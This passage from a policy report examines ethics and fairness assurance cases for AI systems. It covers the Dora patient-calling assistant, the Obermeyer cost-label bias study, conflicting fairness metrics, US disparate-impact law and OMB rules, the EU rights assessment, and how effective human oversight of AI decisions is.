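Kaas and colleagues carried out the first case study of PRAISE on a real system, Dora, an automated assistant made by the British company Ufonia. Dora calls patients in place of a clinician, most often after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a human. By 2023, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned it. The paper's six authors, three from the University of York and three from Ufonia, worked through the modules in four workshops.

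They found good evidence for some of the benefits. In a survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76, 56% rated their willingness to recommend Dora at 9 or 10 out of 10. In another study, 742 of 1,015 patients answered and completed the call, and 60% of those no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. In one cataract service, patients typically waited six weeks for follow-up before Dora was introduced, and the target afterwards was three to four weeks. Dora could also help patients who can't use it, because clinicians have more time for them.

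The 273 patients who didn't complete a call deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Some were probably out, but others may have struggled with the system, and a survey of people who finished their calls would miss them. Kaas and colleagues do identify groups that Dora may leave with worse care, including patients whose first language isn't English, those with complicated needs and those uncomfortable on the telephone.

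Dora could harm clinicians, although the team had assumed that taking away routine calls would help them. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster, while trainees lose a chance to practise. Individual clinicians have little opportunity to refuse Dora because the trust decides whether to use it. They also can't do much once Dora has its list of patients. This is partly a result of Dora's efficiency, since it can ring 80 people at once and no clinician could supervise 80 calls.

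Clinicians could nevertheless take the blame when something goes wrong. Kaas and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who bears responsibility for a system they barely control. They found that earlier work had examined the risks to patients, hospitals and the company more thoroughly than those to clinicians.

The team concluded that Dora did not clearly create any of the forbidden combinations, provided that the limits on clinicians' and patients' autonomy were not "undue". They left open whether those limits were undue, so the conclusion is provisional. They proposed giving patients the choice of a human caller and a phone number for raising concerns, and asked hospitals to clarify who is responsible for Dora's mistakes. They also suggested that hospitals or Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure.

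Porter and colleagues had said that PRAISE would be effective if people could apply it in practice, if it revealed issues other methods miss, and if it led to concrete changes that made the outcome fairer. The case study meets the first condition. It gives some support to the second, though nobody applied a different method to Dora for comparison. The third remains untested because the paper reports proposed changes but no results from them.

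### Letting stakeholders choose the claims

PRAISE fixes the main claims in advance, and stakeholders help fill them in. Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method and free software tool from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, gives project teams more choice. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which a team first reflects on which ethical goals matter, then acts on them during development, and finally justifies the result in an assurance case. The institute suggests five goals (sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and responsible use of data), but a team can substitute its own.

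The team then works out with stakeholders what the goal means for its system. After a series of stakeholder events in 2022, Alan Turing Institute researchers and participants produced two argument patterns for digital mental health products, such as wellness apps. The fairness pattern has four parts: reducing bias, not excluding people, not discriminating, and having an equitable impact. The explainability pattern includes users' ability to make informed decisions, which a purely technical account could easily leave out. The institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* warns that building an assurance case can take a lot of time and staff.

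In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) applied TEA to a model that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They started the fairness argument at the planning stage, with a claim that a suitably diverse team took part, and suggested meeting records as evidence. Those records would show that patients attended, but not that anyone considered their views. A log of each objection and how the developers responded would support the stronger claim that patients influenced the design. The application is illustrative, as the researchers did not follow a product into use.

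In workshops held during the 2023 project, researchers who tried to write a fairness case struggled to find claims about fairness itself rather than good project management. They also noticed that evidence that satisfies one group of stakeholders may not satisfy another. Regulators liked the idea of making developers explain how their systems were fair, but doubted that developers could vouch for how customers would later use them.

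*Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* (Burr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) has since extended TEA to computer models that mirror real objects, with case studies from the British Antarctic Survey and a project on hearts and blood vessels. However, Burr, Arana and colleagues acknowledge a shortage of case studies showing the method used successfully.

Letting a team choose its own goals makes a case more relevant to the people the system affects, but it also lets the team pick the goals it can most easily meet. A company could write an excellent case that its hiring software is explainable and never mention whether it is fair. PRAISE's fixed list makes this harder. TEA cases also usually address one goal at a time, so they don't require anyone to compare one group's gains with another's losses.

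A third method derives the assurance case from users' ethical requirements. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) demonstrates it on software that shortlists job applicants. The users of such software are mainly recruiters, so the method will protect rejected applicants only if whoever writes the case counts them as users too.

### Are the principles too vague to enforce?

Luke Munn argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless because they don't define contested words such as "fairness", isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its main terms, includes a step for resolving conflicts, and leads engineers to practical work such as checking where the training data came from. They also expect regulators to use such frameworks more.

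The reply answers the charge of isolation well, because each principle must ultimately be supported by evidence about a particular system. It is less convincing on vagueness. After four workshops on Dora, Kaas and colleagues still could not say what counts as an "undue" constraint on a clinician. But the pattern did narrow a general worry about autonomy to the question of whether clinicians should be able to opt out, which a hospital can answer.

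Munn is largely right about enforcement. In the TEA workshops, practitioners said that companies usually think about ethics only once they have identified a specific risk, or something has gone wrong and their reputation is in danger. Companies put more resources into privacy and security, where the law has strong requirements. An ethics case will have similar force only if a regulator or a customer can refuse a system that lacks a good one. A hospital can make this a condition of its contract.

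Some philosophers object to principles for a different reason. They think hard cases are unique and people should judge them by comparison with clear ones. Porter and colleagues answer that principles and comparisons can work together. For example, a team considering Dora could ask how hospitals handled consent when they introduced other automated services.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

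The test in PRAISE is whether stakeholders *could* reasonably reject a system, and someone writing an assurance case can try to answer that without meeting any of them. For example, a developer might decide that taxi drivers have no reasonable complaint and record that as a finding.

Porter and colleagues recognise the danger that powerful parties will dominate the final discussion. They recommend that the most vulnerable groups be adequately represented in it, and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep it focused on terms that everyone could accept. The Dora workshops did not meet this standard. Half the authors worked for the developer, and the team put off involving patient representatives and frontline clinicians until a later round. The team still produced findings that were awkward for the company, but it could only guess how clinicians, the group it was most worried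 about, felt about Dora.

Burr and colleagues discuss a related fear, that companies will use ethics cases for "ethics-washing" by presenting only the favourable evidence. They propose opening the argument to public criticism because outsiders are likely to notice if it is weak or incomplete. They accept that privacy, security and trade secrets will sometimes limit what a company can publish. Publication also helps only if critics have time to read the case, which an overworked nurse or a laid-off driver may not have.

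Authors could make more use of real objections. If clinicians refused to use Dora, their refusal would be a defeater that the author would have to answer in the case, even though it would not prove their objection reasonable. Someone independent should then judge the answer. The developer could still write the argument, but it couldn't decide alone that everyone else ought to agree.

### Can benefits outweigh rights?

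Many people reject the idea that enough benefit can make up for anything, which the tables in PRAISE may suggest by putting benefits next to risks and constraints. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person however much others would gain. On this view, if peaceful protesters have a right not to be identified, using face recognition to identify them is wrong no matter how many crimes it would solve.

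PRAISE is closer to this position than its tables suggest. Scanlon developed the idea of reasonable rejection as an alternative to adding up everyone's welfare, and someone whose rights are violated by a system has an obvious reason to reject that system. The rule that no group may bear only risk is also a constraint, since no amount of benefit to other groups can satisfy it.

But the pattern leaves a loophole. Porter and colleagues say that "overriding" benefits in the context may justify exposing people to some risk, and they don't define an undue constraint on autonomy. A police force could therefore call identifying protesters a tolerable constraint and count the solved crimes as a benefit.

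An author can close the loophole by adding claims about rights that the system must satisfy before any comparison begins, such as "the system identifies nobody because they attended a lawful protest". If the evidence doesn't support that claim, the case fails, whatever the benefits table contains. For a fraud model, a similar claim might be that no family loses its payments without a chance to appeal.

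The objection goes too far if it treats every right as absolute. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture without exception, but it allows governments to restrict privacy and peaceful assembly if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for an aim such as public safety. For these rights the benefits matter, but the agency must also show that the restriction is proportionate, which usually means explaining why a less intrusive measure would not have worked. The author should state which kind of right is at stake, because no benefit can justify restricting an absolute right.

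### Does a broader case weaken safety?

An organisation has limited time and money, so staff who work on reputational risk have less time for hazards. Habli and colleagues favour broad arguments, but even they say that narrowly focused studies can provide stronger and more detailed evidence. Convenience and savings may also make a reviewer more forgiving of a weak safety argument.

Dora is an example of this. Kaas and colleagues list its physical, psychological, practical and financial benefits for patients, and conclude that the system is safe. In one study, Dora flagged 94% of the patients whom an eye specialist would have flagged. It therefore missed about 6 in every 100 who needed attention, and given the margin of error, the figure could be as high as 15. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how many a human caller would miss. Kaas and colleagues leave that comparison for future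 work, although it matters more to a patient with an infected eye than most of the benefits they list.

Supporters of the broad approach can reply that it already treats safety separately. The BIG argument gives safety its own module. In PRAISE, only *tolerable* residual risks are supposed to reach the justice module, so a dangerous system should fail before anyone discusses its benefits. A broad case can also uncover safety problems that a narrow one would miss, such as the hazard to patients from an exhausted clinician who sees only difficult cases.

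This reply works only if authors keep to the order. A hospital could enforce the order by having different people review the safety case and the ethics case, and by starting the ethics review only after the safety case has passed. Dora's reviewers would then have asked for the comparison with human callers before they heard about shorter waiting times.

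## Claims that a system does not discriminate

The justice module of PRAISE compares how a system's benefits and risks are distributed among everyone it affects. Discrimination is narrower. It means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or disability, or applying a rule that puts them at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Most countries have laws against it, and developers often try to show that a system does not discriminate by citing a single statistic.

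### Breaking "fair" into smaller claims

In *Fair by design*, Kaas and colleagues argue that measuring a model's errors comes too late, because by then the team has already chosen the problem, the data and the label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. They therefore spread the fairness argument over twelve stages of a system's life, from planning to retirement. In their example, a model that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, the main claims fall under five headings.

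| Subject | Claim | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | An early warning would help every group of patients | Some patients can't get an appointment, so a warning does nothing for them |
| Label | A recorded diagnosis shows who has high blood pressure | People who rarely see a doctor go undiagnosed |
| Data | The training records represent the clinic's patients | Some groups have fewer or patchier records |
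| Error rates | The model misses cases about equally often in every group | Overall accuracy can hide large differences |
| Use | Clinicians act on warnings in the same way for everyone | Staff may dismiss warnings about some patients more readily |

The published details leave the data claim in doubt. The developers used 42,000 of 476,000 records of patients with type 2 diabetes in Bradford. If they chose the most complete records, their sample favours people who see a doctor often. They also filled each missing value with the average from other patients' records. This method is least accurate for patients far from the average, and it distorts the data most for groups whose records have the most gaps. Kaas and colleagues say the assurance case would have to justify this step, but they don't report how the selected patients differed from the rest.

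The claim about error rates has no support yet. The developers used their software's default measures, accuracy and Cohen's kappa (a score for agreement beyond chance), and neither shows which patients the errors affect. A model that is right for 90% of patients could be right for 92% of the majority and 72% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the patients.

Other claims in the argument are hard to test, such as that a suitably diverse team planned the project or that an appropriate team cleaned the data. No reviewer can show such a claim to be false until the author says what would make a team unsuitable. A reviewer could check a more specific claim, such as "At least two patients from each of the clinic's three largest ethnic groups reviewed the plan."

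The argument covers clinicians as well as patients. If the hospital expects doctors to watch for a decline in the model's performance, Kaas and colleagues want the case to include a reason why that is fair to the doctors, for example that the hospital has relieved them of other duties.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example of a biased label comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk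 for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because the developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more difficulty getting care and less reason to trust it. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore understated how ill they were.

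A fairness test that also used cost as its label would have found nothing wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An assurance case could truthfully have cited those figures as evidence of equal treatment. A reviewer would have had reason to look further only if the case had also included a separate claim that cost reflects need equally well in both groups.

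People usually quote the study's estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which no model could fully predict, so their experiments with new labels are a better guide to what a developer could have achieved.

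| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs among the top-scoring 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses among them | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, and the new model was still fairly good at finding expensive patients. The doctors' review had much less effect. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of risk.

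The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than its White patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. That figure comes from past records, so it doesn't show that anyone received better care. The new label also needs its own justification, because patient records omit undiagnosed illnesses, such as kidney disease that no doctor has found.

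In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in healthcare algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the original case and examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients such a tool selects. An input can improve predictions of cost but make the tool worse at finding need. Distance from the nearest clinic might do this, since people who live far away tend to use less care however ill they are. Yet *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* points out that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed health models for bias.

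### Three measures that conflict

Most statistical definitions of fairness fall into three families. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and judges usually keep flagged defendants in jail until trial.

- *Equal selection rates*: the software flags the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates*: people who would not reoffend are equally likely to get a flag whichever group they belong to (equal false-positive rates), and people who would reoffend are equally likely to escape one (equal miss rates).
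- *Equal predictive value*: a flag is equally likely to be right in each group.

Software can rarely satisfy all three together. Suppose that half of the defendants in group A and a fifth of those in group B would reoffend if released. These proportions are the groups' *base rates*. Suppose also that, in both groups, the software misses 20% of the people who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would do so.

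| Per 1,000 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of those) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (80% of them right) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A harmless defendant in group A is four times as likely to go to jail as a harmless defendant in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The general formula, with b for the base rate, v for the predictive value and m for the miss rate, is:

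false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups, and their product is 0.2. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. So if the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly.

Developers can shift the inequality from one measure to another but cannot remove it. If they improved the model for group A, they could lower that group's false-positive rate to 5% while still missing 20% of its reoffenders. A flag would then be right 94% of the time in group A (400 out of 425) and 80% of the time in group B, so judges who treated all flags alike would be jailing people in group B on weaker evidence. Equalizing selection rates would be worse here. If the software flagged 350 people in each group, then even with perfect foresight it would miss at least 150 reoffenders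 in group A and wrongly flag at least 150 people in group B.

This arithmetic lay behind a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was more likely to mistakenly label Black defendants high-risk and White defendants low-risk. Other researchers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both findings can be true. Kaas and colleagues point out that the company that made COMPAS has not made public either the system or its reasons for preferring one measure.

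The formula also takes the base rates as given. Courts mostly learn about reoffending from arrests, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict *measured* crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. If officers arrest people in group A for things they overlook in group B, some of the gap between 500 and 200 comes from error in the label, and none of the three measures will reveal it.

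### Why the case must justify its measure

A developer can usually find some measure on which its system looks fair, so readers have reason to be suspicious of an assurance case that reports only one. The author should state the choice of measure as a claim, give the reasons for it, and report how the system performs on the measures the team rejected.

The reasons for choosing a fairness measure should come from what the system's mistakes do to people. When software ranks head scans, the serious harm is a missed bleed, so the hospital should compare miss rates between groups. A fraud model does most harm when it stops an innocent family's payments, so false-positive rates are the natural comparison. For a care programme with few places, patients with the same score should have the same need whatever their group, so predictive value is a sensible choice as long as the developer measures it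 against need.

Equal selection rates are most useful when past outcomes are the result of exclusion. If a company has rarely promoted women, its promotion records can't show whether a hiring model underrates them. But this measure is easy to game. Kaas and colleagues describe a rule that selects one woman for every man. A company could satisfy it by choosing the women at random, then treat their poor performance as proof that women are unsuited to the work.

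The case also needs a tolerance, because two groups will rarely have identical rates. American employment guidelines have long used a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants, it should investigate a rate below 24% for women. The 80% threshold is convenient, but there is no reason to assume it suits missed cancers or stopped benefits. As with the definition of "acceptably safe", the team should set the tolerance before seeing the results.

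### Small groups

A test provides less evidence about smaller groups. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 5,000 patients, a fifth of whom have the condition, and the tool misses 20% of cases in every group.

| Group | Cases in the test | Missed | Plausible range for the true miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |
| A group making up 5% of patients | 50 | 10 | 10% to 34% |
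| A group making up 1% of patients | 10 | 2 | 3% to 56% |

A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" for the smallest group even if the tool missed twice as many of that group's cases. The same problem affects the triage tool whose misses in a minority group rose from 5 to 9. If the tool and the old process were equally good for that group, chance alone would split the 14 misses at least this unevenly against the tool about one time in five. The hospitals have reason to worry, but they have no proof of harm and no evidence that the tool is fair.

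Testing more groups creates the opposite problem. If a developer compares 40 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will appear to differ by chance alone. Combined groups such as older Black women matter because a tool can work for women overall and for Black patients overall but still fail Black women. These groups also have the fewest cases. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the way they classified patients by race kept them from examining overlapping racial and ethnic identities.

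A hospital with too few patients from a small group can recruit more or pool its results with other hospitals'. If it can do neither, the author should narrow the claim and name the groups for which there is too little evidence. The hospital must also have recorded each patient's group. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the cost algorithm was biased only because the hospital kept data on race, which the algorithm never used. A developer that deletes such data to avoid discrimination therefore also loses the means of detecting it.

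### What the law counts as discrimination

American courts distinguish *disparate treatment*, which is intentional, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces disparate impact to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

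Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, sets out the established test for disparate impact. Workers must first show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose. The workers can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which an organisation can justify only if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

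The cost algorithm shows how the test works, although Title VII itself covers only employment. Nobody intended to harm Black patients, so a claim of disparate treatment would probably fail, but the disparity is clear. The manufacturer could answer that the programme aimed partly to save money and that predicting costs serves that aim. The dispute would then be about whether a model trained on a different label is an equally good alternative. The model trained on chronic illnesses captured 14.8% of those illnesses in its top group, against 10.5% for the cost model, but only 12.1% of costs, against 16.5%. Whether it is equally good depends on whether the programme exists to treat illness or to cut spending.

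Unequal statistics can therefore start a legal claim but don't prove it. Even with identical selection rates for every religion, an employer breaks the law if it rejects one applicant for being Muslim. Setting a lower threshold for one race to correct a disparity can also be unlawful, since American courts rarely allow individuals to be treated differently because of their race. The new label in the Obermeyer study avoided this problem because the model still didn't use race.

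An assurance case should include a search for a less discriminatory alternative, whether or not anyone sues. The search resembles the ALARP duty to look for practicable safety improvements. The team can then cite as evidence a list of the other labels, inputs and thresholds it tried, with the accuracy and disparity of each.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, and other agencies made or proposed similar changes in 2026.

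- In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended its use of the test from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.
- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its own provisions, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports.
- In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*.
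- The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, arguing that such cases exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The housing department has proposed removing its rule as well, the law firm Baker Donelson reports.

The change in employment law rests on a 9 June opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which concluded that Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines, including those with the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional. In its view, statistics matter only when they point to likely intent to discriminate. As Knappenberger describes the opinion, an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, while workers would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and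 that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. On that reading, an employer could defend almost any hiring model that predicts job performance better than chance.

Later in June the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). It has also sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines themselves to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

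The statute has not changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. National Law Review notes that workers can still sue employers for disparate impact under Title VII and state law, and that some states have recently strengthened such claims. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules for lenders. A developer that dropped the disparate-impact claim from its assurance case because federal agencies had lost interest would take a considerable legal risk.

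Some state laws cover AI explicitly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers, regardless of intent. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim, which gives companies a practical reason to keep the kind of evidence an assurance case contains. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by imposing a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The narrower replacement focuses on notice, explanation and human review, and takes effect in January 2027.

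Discrimination law gives an injured person a remedy, which an assurance case can't. A court can also order a company to hand over data. But in most of these disputes nobody has to produce evidence until someone complains, and a rejected applicant seldom knows that a model was involved, let alone what results it gave for other people. An assurance case requires the evidence before anyone is harmed.

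### "High-impact" AI in federal agencies

Federal agencies have separate duties when they use AI themselves. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set them out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) classes both memoranda as "intermediate instruments", tools that turn broad principles into procedures agencies can follow.

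The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, government services, or health. An agency must test such a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

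In the impact assessment, the agency compares the expected benefits with its existing process, describes the data (including any information about protected groups), sets out the likely effects on civil rights, and adds up the costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. An assurance case needn't include the costs or the signature, but authors would do well to include the signature because it identifies who is responsible for the decision.

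An assurance case would supply the argument that OMB doesn't require. Agencies don't have to choose a fairness measure, set a tolerance or explain why their tests are good enough. An agency has to stop using a system if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but it decides for itself what is proper. It could record false-positive rates of 20% and 5% for two groups, describe some extra training for staff, obtain the signature and go ahead. The duty also covers only "unlawful discrimination", so an agency has less to mitigate if federal lawyers regard less as unlawful.

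The definition is also open to dispute. Under OMB's definition, AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, but only if its output is a *principal* basis for that decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. Yet if a model ranks 2,000 applicants and an official reads only the top 50, the ranking has in effect eliminated the other 1,950.

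The rules also exempt small pilot projects, intelligence agencies and national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB ties each waiver to a specific system and requires the officer to renew it every year. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's updated policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the list of prohibited uses. An assurance case has no waivers, and if its author leaves a claim unsupported, readers can still see the gap.

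### The European rights assessment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score individuals' credit or to price their life or health insurance. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027.

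Before first using the system, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must then explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

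The duty falls on the user because the maker of a benefits model can't know how a particular city will treat the families it flags. The list of affected groups would also help with an assurance case, whose author might otherwise test only the groups for which data exist. But as with many impact assessments, the organisation doesn't have to reach a verdict on the system or show that its safeguards work. A city could complete that part of the form by writing "risk: wrongful suspension of payments to migrant families; measure: staff review". In an assurance case, "staff review prevents wrongful suspensions" is a claim, and the city would need to find out how many wrongful suspensions the staff had prevented.

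### A human-rights assurance case

One proposal would have joined the two kinds of document. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, designed a process for the Council of Europe, the 46-country body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. A team would start by answering a questionnaire about the system's context, which would automatically generate a report on the risks and the goals to concentrate on. The team would then work with the people affected to assess the system's impact on their rights, and agree on measures to reduce the harm. Finally, it would build an assurance case to show that it had achieved what it promised.

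The team builds the assurance case in three steps, which it repeats as the project develops. It sets goals and decides what properties the system and the project need to meet them, acts to establish those properties, and collects evidence of what it did. For a benefits model, the goal might be fairness, and one property might be a false-positive rate that differs by no more than two percentage points between groups. The team might then retrain the model with a better label and use a new test as evidence.

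This order addresses the main weakness of an impact assessment, because each harm on the list leads to a claim that someone has to support. But the goals that Leslie and colleagues give as examples (safety, sustainability, accountability and fairness) are not rights, so whoever writes the case has to argue separately that achieving the goals is enough to respect each right the system threatens. A model could, for example, meet its fairness goal and still violate every group's right to privacy equally. At the third step, a team may also offer evidence that it acted, such as a record that it retrained the model, when the claim needs evidence that the disparity fell.

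The Council of Europe replaced the assurance case with a mitigation plan in the method it approved in November 2024, which countries may use voluntarily. The method keeps the risk analysis, the consultation and the impact assessment. A public body that follows it will have a plan for addressing each threat to people's rights, but it won't have to argue from evidence that the planned measures are enough.

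## Claims about human control

Organisations often answer doubts about an AI system by promising that a human makes the final decision. That promise usually combines two claims. The *review claim* is that staff can catch the system's errors before they do harm. The *appeal claim* is that the people affected can learn of a decision, understand it and have it changed. Either claim can hold without the other, since an official might check every fraud flag but never tell families why their payments stopped, or a family might have a strong right of appeal against decisions that no official reviewed.

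OMB's memorandum for American agencies lists oversight and appeals separately, and an assurance case should do the same, because evidence for one claim doesn't support the other. The importance of each claim also depends on the harm. An appeal can restore a stopped payment but can't undo a missed brain bleed, so the case for the scan-ranking tool depends almost entirely on the review claim.

### What a reviewer needs

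*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk, know about the risk and the action, be in control of what they do, and want to reduce the risk. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that poor working conditions can wear down attention and motivation. In an assurance case, these conditions for effective oversight become five testable claims.

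| The reviewer has | Evidence that proves little | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | A policy that staff review every case | Logged minutes per case, set against the time a careful review takes |
| Enough information | Access to the model's score | Access to the records needed to reach an independent answer |
| Authority | A written power to override | Records of overrides, and of what happened to the staff who made them |
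| Skill | A training certificate | Results on test cases with known answers |
| Errors they can detect | The reviewer's general accuracy | The share of the model's own errors they catch with its advice on the screen |

Time is often the first of these to run out, with or without AI. When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, a court can grant the creditor a default judgment. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court have about four minutes a case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained law students to apply the requirements carefully, which took them an average of 14 minutes a case. In 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, they found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum.

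Formal authority to overrule an AI may also give people little real control. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing can feel safer.

Some errors can't be detected in any single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a model's performance across a population.

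Discrimination is hard to spot in individual decisions. A recruiter who sees one rejected woman can't tell that the model rejects too many women. In a European Commission experiment, some 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). An agency that cites staff review as its protection against discrimination therefore has the wrong evidence, and needs error rates for each group.

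### How many errors review removes

Suppose a model decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors and leaves 20, so the final error rate is 2%.

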